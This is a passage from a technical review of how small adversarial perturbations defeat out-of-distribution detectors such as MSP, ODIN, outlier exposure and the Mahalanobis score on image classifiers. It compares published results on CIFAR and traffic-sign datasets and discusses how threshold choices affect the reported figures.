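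Even on clean images, the shift does not always help. When Liang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 DenseNet against cropped scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, the best η was zero, and using 0.0014 raised FPR95 from about 8% to 13.8%. Corbière tried a similar shift on another CIFAR-10 network in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022). The shift improved OOD detection against photographs of house numbers, but against three other outlier datasets the best shift was again zero.

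### Why outlier exposure does not escape

OE lowers confidence at the outliers it samples, but an attacker can move away from those points. The training loss on an outlier depends only on the logits at that exact image. At best, all ten logits are equal and the MSP is 0.1, but this doesn't directly limit the derivatives. If the derivatives still average 0.5, changing each pixel by one grey level can put some class's logit 6 above the others and raise the MSP to 0.978. To start from a uniform output, the attacker would only need a targeted loss.

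Training on more outliers can't cover all the slightly changed versions of each one. If every colour value can go up by one grey level, go down by one or stay the same, a single CIFAR image has 3³⁰⁷² variants. Networks generalise, so training doesn't need to include every variant, but low confidence on the sampled images doesn't reliably extend to nearby ones.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uniform probabilities on smoothed noise images, which is essentially OE with noise as the outliers. Its average confidence on new noise images was 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes, compared with 82.5% for an ordinarily trained network. They then used PGD to search near the noise images for images that the classifier would label with high confidence. Average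 confidence rose to 98.5%, and AUROC fell from 100% to 3.2%.

In another run, they trained on the most confident image that PGD could find near each noise image, and average confidence under attack was only 11.2%. Both runs used the same architecture and the same kind of noise, so the difference very likely comes from training on the area around each noise image as well as the image itself.

The comparison with OE used a budget of 0.3, or about 76 grey levels, so it provides little evidence about a change of one level. The failure is also not inevitable, since training on plain noise was enough to keep average confidence at 10.2% on handwritten digits under the same attack.

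### High confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues' main result concerns a different weakness of softmax confidence and applies to ReLU networks, whose basic operation replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

For almost any input x, αx stays in a single region once α is large enough, because the regions are convex and finite in number. In that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases. Unless two classes have the same linear function apart from the constant, which is very unlikely in a trained network, one logit's lead over the rest grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

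Dividing the logits by a temperature does not prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit and α only has to be larger. Hein and colleagues also tested the effect by scaling up random noise images until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median α of 8.1.

Both this result and the small-perturbation attack rely on the network being nearly linear, but they are separate problems. Scaling by 8.1 would take a grey level of 120 to 972, far outside the valid range. Because valid pixel values are bounded, the theorem doesn't apply directly to valid images, although Hein and colleagues found that noise scaled up and then clipped back into the valid range usually still got high confidence. The attack changes each pixel of an ordinary photograph by at most one grey level, so its success depends on how steep the logits are near that photograph rather than on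 how they behave far from it.

Preventing overconfidence far from the training data may therefore leave a detector sensitive to small changes in its input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. The proof does not limit how much a change of one grey level per pixel can alter the score of an ordinary photograph.

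### How far to trust the linear account

The linear formula uses the derivatives at the original image, but these may change as the image is perturbed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give a bound that needs no approximation. A perturbation of size ε can change the gap between two logits by at most ε times the largest sum of the gap's absolute derivatives anywhere in the permitted range. If that sum never exceeded 1,536, the value in the worked example, no perturbation of up to about 1.3 grey levels per pixel could change the ID image's label.

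The bound limits the damage, but an attack may not be able to reach it. The largest sum is hard to find in a deep network, so Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling gradients near the image and extrapolating to the maximum. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still covers this method. The samples can miss a steeper point, so the estimate doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that certified training aims for.

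The best experimental support comes from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. They trained CIFAR-10 networks, some with a penalty on large gradients and others on attacked images, and attacked them with PGD at a budget of about 1.3 grey levels. The average size of the gradients predicted almost exactly how often an attack changed the label, whichever training method they had used. Penalising gradients also gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness as training on PGD images. If curvature mattered much at this budget, the two methods should have differed more.

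Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected an earlier version of the linear account, which predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the number of input values, d. Networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, so the typical derivative shrinks like 1/√d and the total shift grows only like √d. They tested this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side, copying pixels to fill the space, and training a network for each size. The summed gradients grew like √d as predicted, while accuracy stayed the same. In the worked example, going from 32 to 256 pixels per side would multiply the shift by eight, from 6 to 48. Strong training against attacks weakened this growth and eventually removed it.

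However, this evidence comes from attacks on the classifier and uses gradients of the classification loss. Liang and colleagues' comparison of ID and OOD gradients is more relevant to detectors, because at T = 1000 the gradient of ODIN's log score is almost exactly proportional to the gradient of g. But they ran no attacks, so they did not test whether these gradients predict how far an attack will move a score.

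The linear explanation should become less accurate as the perturbation budget grows. In a linear network, a single full-size step would find the best perturbation, and PGD's further steps would gain nothing. Liang and colleagues saw detection get worse when ODIN's own shift was too large, and suspected curvature was the reason.

The worked example also assumes that one perturbation can move the leading logit equally against all nine others. Real perturbations may move it less evenly, which matters more for ODIN than for MSP. Suppose the attacker brings one rival logit level with the leader and leaves the other eight logits 8 units behind. MSP drops to 0.499, but the score at T = 1000 drops only from 0.10072 to 0.10064, still well above the clean OOD image's 0.10018. An attack on ODIN has to close the average gap between the leading logit and the others. Algorithm 1 encourages this by pushing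 the probabilities towards uniform.

One grey level is not always enough. Chen and colleagues also attacked detectors for a classifier of German traffic signs. There, MSP's AUROC fell from 98.5% to 73.3% at one grey level (1/255) and to 26.1% at two. On CIFAR-10, one grey level lowered it to 10.3%. Under the linear account, the difference from CIFAR-10 would come from larger gaps between ID and OOD images, smaller gradients, or both.

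## How far do MSP, ODIN and outlier exposure fall under attack?

On CIFAR-10, MSP, ODIN and OE usually score an attacked OOD image above an attacked ID image when the attack can change each colour value by at most one grey level. If the limit is two levels, the detectors almost always do so. OE resists attack better when the classifier recognises traffic signs, but its performance there also drops as the limit increases.

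The main measurements date from 2019 and 2020. Sehwag and colleagues attacked only OOD images, with budgets of 8 and 16 grey levels, and counted how many ODIN accepted as ID. Chen and colleagues attacked both ID and OOD images, starting from a budget of one grey level, and tested MSP, ODIN and OE on the same network architecture.

### ODIN against attacked outliers

Sehwag and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 DenseNet that Liang and colleagues had trained for ODIN, with the same temperature of 1000 and the same shift of 0.0014. They set the threshold to accept 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images. ODIN then rejected more than 78% of the unattacked images in every outlier set. Next they ran 100 PGD steps on each outlier, pushing it towards a randomly chosen class. These are the shares of attacked outliers that ODIN accepted, in per cent:

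| Starting images | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 74.4 | 97.4 |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6 | 98.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 72.6 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 |

An attack can succeed even when the outlier doesn't resemble the training data. Attacked handwritten digits got past ODIN about as often as attacked photographs did, though digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 images.

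Noise is the exception, but only on this network, since nearly all the attacked noise images got past ODIN on a Wide ResNet.

The same attack was much less effective against the confidence-calibrated classifier, which is related to OE but trained on synthetic outliers. Without an attack, this detector missed 16.5% of the ImageNet images and 11.7% of the VOC12 images. With a budget of 8/255 it missed 46.4% and 47.1%, and with 16/255 it missed 47.5% and 47.2%. Doubling the budget therefore barely raised the miss rates, whereas against ODIN it raised the attack's success rate on ImageNet images from 68.8% to 97.4%.

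Even a detector that was robust at 8/255 would probably weaken noticeably at twice that budget. The plateau therefore supports Sehwag and colleagues' suspicion that the gradients were uninformative, and the 47.5% is better read as a limit of this attack than as a measure of the detector's robustness. The networks also differed, as the confidence-calibrated classifier was a VGG13 that labelled only 80.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 95.2% for the DenseNet.

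### One grey level on both sides

In work first posted in 2020, Chen and colleagues trained DenseNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They tested each network against six sets of OOD images, including textures, indoor and outdoor scenes and, for the CIFAR networks, house numbers. They used Algorithm 1 to attack every test image, both ID and OOD, with ten steps and a budget of 1/255.

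The table gives their CIFAR results in per cent, averaged over the six OOD sets. "OE with ODIN" means ODIN's score computed on a network trained with OE.

| Training data | Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, clean | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 91.61 | 10.34 | 51.67 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 93.92 | 28.45 | 25.76 | 93.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 98.54 | 25.13 | 4.47 | 99.99 |
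| CIFAR-10 | OE with ODIN | 98.55 | 34.29 | 4.17 | 99.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 71.89 | 2.39 | 81.72 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 83.63 | 21.02 | 58.84 | 98.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 87.73 | 2.94 | 56.49 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | OE with ODIN | 90.14 | 20.02 | 47.59 | 99.49 |

Every attacked AUROC is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. For MSP on CIFAR-10, the attacked OOD image scored higher than the attacked ID image in almost nine out of ten pairs. For OE, the best single method on clean CIFAR-10 images, this happened in three out of four pairs. On CIFAR-100, OE's advantage over MSP almost disappeared under attack.

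Choosing a better threshold would not have made these detectors effective. For MSP and OE, the lowest detection error over all thresholds was 50.00% on both CIFAR datasets, the worst possible value. ODIN did slightly better on CIFAR-10, at 46.73%.

An MSP detector on a network that Chen and colleagues trained against such attacks kept an AUROC of 91.26% on CIFAR-10, so softmax confidence can hold up better than this. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses the network's internal features, fell to 32.54%, so the problem also affects detectors that don't rely on softmax.

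The averages hide large differences between the OOD sets. Here are the attacked AUROCs on CIFAR-10, set by set:

| OOD images | MSP | ODIN | OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 20.08 | 63.22 | 30.89 |
| iSUN scenes | 20.01 | 60.54 | 30.56 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 9.51 | 24.90 | 28.11 |
| Textures | 5.09 | 11.69 | 28.04 |
| Places365 scenes | 2.15 | 6.43 | 13.72 |
| House numbers | 5.23 | 3.95 | 19.47 |

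The first two rows account for much of ODIN's 28.45% average. Over the other four sets it averages only 11.7%, and on house numbers it does slightly worse than MSP. On clean images, ODIN separated the first two sets from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 99%. That wide initial gap may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the cropped LSUN scenes started nearly as high, at 98.82%, and fell to 24.90%.

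OE's results vary less across the six outlier sets, and it beats ODIN on four of them. A different selection of outliers could therefore easily have put OE's average ahead of ODIN's.

Chen and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, with fixed random seeds. One run is enough to show that a fall from 98.54% to 25.13% is real, but not that ODIN's 28.45% is better than OE's 25.13%. Results can vary a lot between networks even without an attack. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) trained two CIFAR-10 networks with OE. The Wide ResNet rejected every unattacked image of Gaussian noise, while the DenseNet accepted 99.5% of them.

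Chen and colleagues tested only 32 × 32 pixel images, including resized traffic signs, so their results don't directly show what happens with larger images. Theory gives little reason to expect detectors to be safer on larger images, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the combined effect of small changes grows with image size under ordinary training.

More varied training data can also make a detector fail without an attack. When Song and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, ODIN missed 86.4% of unattacked VOC12 photographs and every noise image.

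### Why the two sets of ODIN results look contradictory

In Sehwag and colleagues' test, ODIN missed 68.8% of the ImageNet images attacked with a perturbation of eight grey levels. In Chen and colleagues' test, its FPR95 was 93.45% with a perturbation of one grey level. Both groups used a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and ran ODIN with the same temperature and input shift. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the smaller perturbation did more damage.

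Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.90 gives clean ID images scores from 0.90 to 0.99 and every clean outlier a score of 0.50. Suppose also that an attack can move any score by 0.25.

If the attacker perturbs only the outliers, their scores rise to 0.75, but the detector still rejects all of them. As Sehwag and colleagues measure success, the attack's success rate is 0%.

If the attacker also perturbs the ID images, their scores fall to between 0.65 and 0.74. Every attacked outlier then scores higher than every attacked ID image, so AUROC is 0%. To compute FPR95, the evaluator lowers the threshold to about 0.65 so that the detector accepts 95% of the attacked ID images. At that threshold the detector also accepts every outlier, so FPR95 is 100%.

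The two cases use the same attack strength but differ in which images the attacker perturbs and whether the threshold changes with those images. If the threshold stayed at 0.90, the detector would instead reject every attacked ID image and every outlier.

The teams also used different outliers, numbers of steps and attack losses, so no simple conversion would make their figures comparable. Sehwag and colleagues' results are closer to what happens when an attacker tries to get an out-of-distribution image past a detector with a fixed threshold. Chen and colleagues' results show how well the score still separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images when the attacker can perturb both.

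### Larger budgets and the traffic-sign exception

Chen and colleagues repeated the two-sided attack with budgets of up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, but not on CIFAR-100. These are the AUROCs, in per cent:

| Training data | Detector | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 10.34 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 28.45 | 5.67 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
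| CIFAR-10 | OE | 25.13 | 5.99 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE with ODIN | 34.29 | 8.89 | 2.76 | 2.69 |
| Traffic signs | MSP | 73.27 | 26.11 | 6.79 | 6.39 |
| Traffic signs | ODIN | 75.41 | 27.38 | 6.94 | 6.52 |
| Traffic signs | OE | 96.09 | 83.06 | 68.62 | 66.91 |
| Traffic signs | OE with ODIN | 97.18 | 84.56 | 69.71 | 68.02 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the perturbation from 1/255 to 2/255 removes most of the differences between the detectors. ODIN's AUROC lead over MSP shrinks from 18 percentage points to less than 5, and no detector has an AUROC above 9%. At 4/255, every detector ranks almost all pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in the wrong order.

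On the traffic signs, MSP and ODIN are still well above chance at 1/255, then fall in the same way about one grey level later. OE has an AUROC of 99.92% on clean images, loses less than four points at 1/255 and never falls below chance in this test.

Every image has 3,072 colour values, so image size can't explain the difference between the datasets. The sign classifier's outputs seem harder to change in general. Chen and colleagues also attacked the classifiers' labels with a budget of 1/255. The ordinary sign network still labelled 88.47% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 25.38% for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.29% for the CIFAR-100 network. This fits the linear account, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether wider gaps between the logits or smaller gradients matter more.

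OE improved detection under attack but didn't make the labels more robust. The sign network trained with OE labelled 83.99% of the attacked images correctly, slightly fewer than the ordinary network did, so general robustness doesn't explain OE's extra resistance.

A likelier explanation is that OE can more easily separate its auxiliary outliers from traffic signs than from CIFAR images. Many of these outliers, which come from 80 Million Tiny Images, probably look like CIFAR images, and few look like German road signs. OE can therefore push the scores of signs and outliers further apart, so an attacker has to change an input's score more. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by training the sign network with outliers that resemble signs, such as shop logos.

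On the signs, OE withstands perturbations about three grey levels larger than MSP does before its detection performance falls to a similar level. OE has an AUROC of 66.91% and a lowest detection error of 26.37% at 4/255, while MSP has an AUROC of 73.27% and an error of 26.02% at 1/255.

OE fails at a smaller perturbation when measured by FPR95, the stricter measure, than when measured by AUROC. On clean images, all four detectors had an FPR95 below 2%. At 1/255, FPR95 was 97.59% for MSP, 75.94% for ODIN, 25.85% for OE and 14.14% for OE with ODIN. At 2/255, OE's FPR95 rose to 96.79%, although its AUROC was still 83.06%.

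Both OE figures can be right because they depend on different parts of the score distribution. FPR95 requires a threshold that accepts 95% of the attacked signs. If the attack drives slightly more than 5% of the signs to very low scores, the threshold must be low enough to accept some of them, and it then accepts nearly all the outliers too. AUROC weights every pair of sign and outlier equally, so a small group of badly damaged signs affects it much less. The best threshold here was stricter, with a detection error of 16.09% at 2/255, but it rejected more signs.

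The last column of the table needs some caution. Going from 2/255 to 3/255 lowered OE's AUROC on the signs by more than 14 points, but going from 3/255 to 4/255 lowered it by less than 2. The accuracy of the ordinary sign classifier levelled off in the same way, falling from 65.46% to 47.91% and then to 47.20%. OE's AUROC was not near zero at 3/255, so a lack of room to fall can't explain why it levelled off.

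The attack may be too short. At a budget of 4/255, a colour value can need eight of the attack's ten steps to cross the permitted range, which leaves few steps to correct a change in the wrong direction. A longer attack might push OE below 66.91%, so that figure is best read as an upper limit on OE's performance at this budget.

### Does ODIN resist better than MSP?

In the CIFAR tests at 1/255, ODIN kept a higher average AUROC than MSP, but this may be partly because Algorithm 1 is poorly suited to attacking ODIN. On the traffic signs, ODIN led by only about two points.

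Song and colleagues used an attack that took account of the detector. Their attacker minimises

λ · D(x) + cross-entropy to a target class

where D(x) is the detector's own measure of how foreign the image looks, and λ sets how much weight it gets. The first term gets the image accepted, and the second gives it the label the attacker wants. They ran between 100 and 1,000 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255, tried different values of λ and reported the best result. They perturbed only the outliers and kept the threshold that accepts 95% of clean ID images, so these percentages of missed outliers count the same thing as Sehwag and colleagues' figures. The network was a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

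| Outliers | ODIN, clean | ODIN, attacked | OE, clean | OE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 99.2 |
| VOC12 | 17.8 | 100.0 | 23.4 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.7 | 100.0 | 31.1 | 100.0 |
| Internet photographs | 30.3 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.3 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 71.2 |
| Uniform noise | 12.1 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 21.8 |

On this network, ODIN accepted every attacked image from the four picture sets, 1,000 from each. The network also gave every image the label the attacker had chosen.

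The ImageNet figure was 68.8% in the 2019 test with the same budget, but the rise to 100% may not be due entirely to the better attack, because the network also changed. For Gaussian noise, the change of network probably explains nearly all of the rise from 0% to 99.6%, since the 2019 attack had already succeeded almost every time on a Wide ResNet. Separating the two effects for photographs would require testing both attacks on the same network.

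OE did no better than ODIN on pictures, but it still rejected 28.8% of the attacked Gaussian noise and 78.2% of the attacked uniform noise. The logits may respond weakly to pixel changes around noise images, or the search may have stopped too early. A flat softmax output can't fully explain the result, because a targeted loss still has a strong gradient where the output is flat. This resistance gives limited protection in practice, since an attacker starting from noise could use a larger budget.

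Song and colleagues also tested Network Agnostophobia, which, like OE, trains a classifier to be uncertain about real outliers. It missed between 96.3% and 99.5% of the attacked pictures. Training for uncertainty on outliers alone therefore doesn't limit this kind of attack to about 47%, as it seemed to for the confidence-calibrated classifier. This makes real robustness a less likely explanation for that classifier's result, but it doesn't prove that its gradients were responsible, because it had a different network and learned from synthetic outliers.

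ODIN also shows no clear advantage over MSP in more recent measurements. Stoica and colleagues attacked either the ID images or the outliers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the ID images attacked, AUROC fell to 24.81% for ODIN and 27.89% for MSP. With the outliers attacked, it fell to 5.62% for ODIN and 3.76% for MSP.

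## Is it easier to get familiar inputs rejected or foreign inputs accepted?

For both MSP and ODIN on CIFAR-10, an attacker does more damage by raising the scores of OOD images than by lowering the scores of ID images. The same is true of MSP on CIFAR-100, but at larger budgets lowering ID scores damages ODIN more. How much either attack matters in practice depends on what the system does after a rejection and on how its operator sets the threshold.

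### The harm in each direction

In Chen and colleagues' traffic-sign example, the outlier attack may make a car brake for a mailbox, and the inlier attack may keep it from acting on a real stop sign.

The harm from rejecting a stop sign depends heavily on the car's fallback. A car that ignores rejected images drives through the junction, while one that slows down or alerts a driver loses only some time. A false acceptance does not trigger the fallback, because the system treats the image as familiar. In biometric authentication, one of the applications that Sehwag and colleagues list, the outlier attack would let a stranger in and the inlier attack would lock a legitimate user out.

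Researchers studied the outlier attack first. Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to consider attacked in-distribution images as a threat to the detector.

Sehwag and colleagues also showed that a traffic-sign classifier can mistake printed foreign images for real signs when it receives them through a camera. Those tests allowed larger changes than the budgets discussed here and involved no OOD detector, so they do not show that such images would also get past one.

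### One attack at a time

In 2026, Stoica and colleagues measured the two directions separately as baselines for their own noise-based detector, ROSS. They used 40 PGD steps on ResNet-18 networks and attacked either the ID images or the OOD images, leaving the others clean. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over six outlier sets. The clean values come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested the same network design on the same six sets.

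| Training data | Detector | Clean | Attacked images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 89.8 | ID | 68.44 | 48.73 | 27.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 89.8 | OOD | 57.81 | 25.06 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 86.3 | ID | 69.08 | 50.43 | 24.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 86.3 | OOD | 52.57 | 25.85 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 78.6 | ID | 49.66 | 32.40 | 18.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 78.6 | OOD | 43.06 | 21.83 | 5.73 |
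| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 79.5 | ID | 54.01 | 27.76 | 4.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 79.5 | OOD | 52.81 | 31.36 | 10.90 |

Attacking outliers harms detection more than attacking in-distribution (ID) images in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions are ODIN on CIFAR-100 at 4/255 and 8/255. For MSP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the outlier scores below the ID image in 28% of pairs when the ID image is attacked, but in fewer than 4% when the outlier is attacked.

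### Why raising scores does more damage

Part of the explanation is where the clean scores lie. Suppose a ten-class network gives four ID images MSP scores of 0.90, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999, and four OOD images scores of 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95. The ID image scores higher in 15 of the 16 ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 94%.

An outlier attack can make any of the ten classes the top prediction, and there is no limit on how far that class's logit can exceed the others. If the attack raises the confidence of all four OOD images to 0.9995, they score higher than every ID image and AUROC drops to 0%.

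An inlier attack has less room to change the score. Once it has lowered the largest logit to match the second largest, lowering it further only makes the other logit the largest. When two classes are tied and the rest share a little probability, MSP is about 0.45. If all four ID images reach that value, they still score above the OOD image at 0.30, so AUROC is 25%. To get below 0.30, the attack would have to spread the probability over at least four classes.

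Scores from real networks are consistent with this. In a set of examples from CIFAR-10 models, Sehwag and colleagues report a mean confidence of 0.99 for clean ID images, 0.53 for clean OOD images, and 1.00 for attacked OOD images.

Ties between classes can't fully explain the asymmetry, though. Stoica and colleagues also tested the energy score, log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)), which an attacker can reduce by lowering all the logits together. Its gradient doesn't fade at high confidence either. The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were still lopsided, with an AUROC of 20.79% under the inlier attack and 3.24% under the outlier attack.

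How easily the scores change probably matters too. Stoica and colleagues added random noise to images and measured how much the GEN score varied. On CIFAR-10, the score usually varied more for OOD images than for ID images, and ranking images by this variation alone gave an AUROC of 70.45%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was only 34.35%, which means the score usually varied more for ID images.

The attacks on GEN at 8/255 follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 26.04% under the inlier attack and 3.51% under the outlier attack, while on CIFAR-100 it was 3.69% and 5.87%. Two datasets are too few to generalize from, and random noise is much milder than an attack, but the match suggests that the group less stable under noise is easier to attack.

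MSP doesn't follow this pattern on CIFAR-100, probably because its fading gradient weakens the inlier attack. A better inlier attack might remove much of the asymmetry there.

### Does ODIN's upward shift protect it?

ODIN shifts every image towards higher confidence before scoring it. Stoica and colleagues argue that this partly protects ODIN against attacks that also raise the score, but leaves it vulnerable to attacks that lower the score.

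Their evidence is ODIN's result on CIFAR-100 at 4/255. In their table, AUROC was 27.76% under the inlier attack and 31.36% under the outlier attack, which weakly supports their claim that ODIN struggles more against the inlier attack. In the text, they swap the two labels and conclude the opposite.

CIFAR-10 contradicts the claim at every budget, since the outlier attack always did far more damage to ODIN than the inlier attack.

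An upward shift in confidence directly counters an inlier attack by restoring some of the confidence that the attacker removed. It could help against an outlier attack only if it raised the scores of clean ID images more than those of attacked outliers. That might happen if the attack had already pushed the outliers close to the highest score they could reach.

Even then, ODIN's shift would help only a little. Chen and colleagues used a shift of 0.0014 on CIFAR-10, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move each pixel about 22 times as far. If ID and OOD images responded equally strongly to pixel changes, the shift could recover at most about a twentieth of what the attacker gained.

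A comparison with MSP gives the claim slightly more support. Under the outlier attack on CIFAR-100, ODIN's AUROC was 5 to 10 points higher than MSP's at all three budgets. On CIFAR-10, it was 5 points lower at 2/255 and less than 2 points higher at the other two budgets. But ODIN also uses a high temperature, so even the CIFAR-100 advantage may have nothing to do with the shift. Running ODIN with the same temperature and no shift would separate the effects of temperature and shift, but Stoica and colleagues report no such run.

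### Attacking both sides at once

Two attacks that each leave the confidence ranking unchanged can reverse it when combined. If an ID image's leading logit is 8 above the others and an OOD image's is 2 above, lowering the ID lead to 4 or raising the OOD lead to 6 keeps the order, but doing both reverses it.

If the confidence scores of both images respond equally and roughly linearly to perturbation, a two-sided attack closes the gap between them twice as fast, so it should do about as much damage as a one-sided attack with twice the budget.

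Published results don't match this rule well. Chen and colleagues' two-sided attack at 1/255 reduced MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 10.34%, while each of Stoica and colleagues' one-sided attacks at 2/255 left it above 57%. The two groups used different networks, attack objectives and outlier sets, which must account for much of the discrepancy, so it can't all be attributed to attacking both sides.

A one-sided result sets an upper limit on AUROC under a two-sided attack, as long as neither attack moves a score the wrong way, because attacking the second group can then only lower AUROC. On Stoica and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, a two-sided attack on MSP at 8/255 would therefore leave an AUROC of at most 3.76%. One-sided results can't be inferred from a two-sided one, because a two-sided AUROC near zero could come mostly from either side. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust*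 (2022) avoids this problem by comparing attacks on ID images only, on OOD images only and on both.

### Where the threshold comes from

The compounding affects only measures that compare attacked images with each other. A deployed detector with a fixed threshold scores each image separately, so an attack on a stop sign doesn't make it easier to get a mailbox accepted.

The eight images from the earlier example show how much this matters. A threshold just below 0.90 accepts all four clean ID images and one clean OOD image. The "fixed" columns keep that threshold, while the last column resets it so that the detector still accepts all four ID images after the attack, which is how FPR95 sets the threshold with so few images.

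| Attacked | AUROC | ID rejected, fixed | OOD accepted, fixed | OOD accepted, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| OOD only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ID only | 25% | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Both | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row is misleading because the attacker altered only ID images, yet resetting the threshold makes the attack appear as a rise in accepted outliers from 25% to 75%. With a fixed threshold, the same attack causes only false rejections.

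Chen and colleagues define robust error for a given detector, which implies a fixed threshold. But they report the lowest detection error over all thresholds, so they choose that threshold after the attack. Their definition of FPR95, applied to attacked in-distribution images, also implies resetting the threshold after the attack.

The instructions for the released code don't settle whether the threshold is reset for attacked images. *robust ood detection*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, gives one command for clean images and the same command with an extra "--adv" switch for attacked ones. It mentions no way to carry a threshold over from the clean run to the attacked one, which is consistent with a reset.

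Ordinary evaluation code would also reset the threshold. The evaluation function in detectors, a Python library unconnected with either paper, computes the error curve from a set of ID scores and a set of OOD scores. If the ID scores come from attacked images, the 95% threshold is based on those images too. To use a fixed threshold, an evaluator has to compute it from clean images first and then apply it separately.

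Stoica and colleagues' FPR95 figures are also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues, whose protocol they follow, treat OOD as the positive class, which makes FPR95 the share of ID images that are rejected. Stoica and colleagues don't say whether they kept this convention, but elsewhere they describe the standard FPR95 threshold as the 5th percentile of ID scores, which suggests that they didn't.

The meaning of FPR95 here depends on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. For MSP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the reported FPR95 is 74.24% under the inlier attack and 92.59% under the outlier attack. If ID is the positive class, clean ID images set the threshold during the outlier attack, so a deployed detector would accept 92.59% of the attacked outliers. The 74.24% would then come from a threshold that the inlier attack had lowered. If OOD is the positive class, clean outliers set the threshold during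 the inlier attack, so the detector would reject 74.24% of the attacked ID images. The 92.59% would then come from a threshold that the outlier attack had raised.

Under either convention, only one of the two figures uses a threshold set on clean images, so comparing them can't show which attack is easier against a deployed detector. That comparison requires the share of attacked ID images rejected and the share of attacked OOD images accepted, both at the same threshold chosen beforehand. Stoica and colleagues don't report these two numbers together.

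The answer also depends on the threshold. In a ten-class network where one logit leads nine equal ones, an MSP threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of 4.4. The ID image with a lead of 8 must then lose 3.6 to be rejected, while the OOD image with a lead of 2 must gain only 2.4 to be accepted. At a threshold of 0.99, which corresponds to a lead of 6.8, the ID image must lose only 1.2, while the OOD image must gain 4.8. Raising the threshold thus makes it harder to get a mailbox accepted as a stop sign and easier to get a real stop sign rejected.

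## Do other scores or larger models resist the attack?

Most other scores and larger models don't resist the attack. Detectors that measure distances in a network's internal features, or that rely on large pretrained models, often fall below chance when an attacker changes each pixel value by one to three grey levels. Several of the much better published figures come from attacks on the classifier, which don't test whether the detector resists attack.

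### The Mahalanobis score

Before a network computes its logits, its earlier layers turn the image into lists of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis detector asks how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. For each class c it uses the average feature vector μ_c, and for all classes together one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. In a given layer with features f(x), the score is

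M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction scaled by its usual spread. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 units from the mean lowers the score by 2²/4 = 1 in the first feature and by 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second. Features that vary little among training images therefore affect the score most.

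The full detector also shifts the image slightly to raise M, much as ODIN does, and adds up the scores of several layers with weights α. Logistic regression learns the weights from ID and OOD examples and turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sum over layers of α · M + b)))

Chen and colleagues attack this number with their Algorithm 2, which uses the same loop as Algorithm 1. The loss is −log p for an ID image and −log(1 − p) for an OOD image. This time the attack raises the loss, so p falls for ID images and rises for OOD images.

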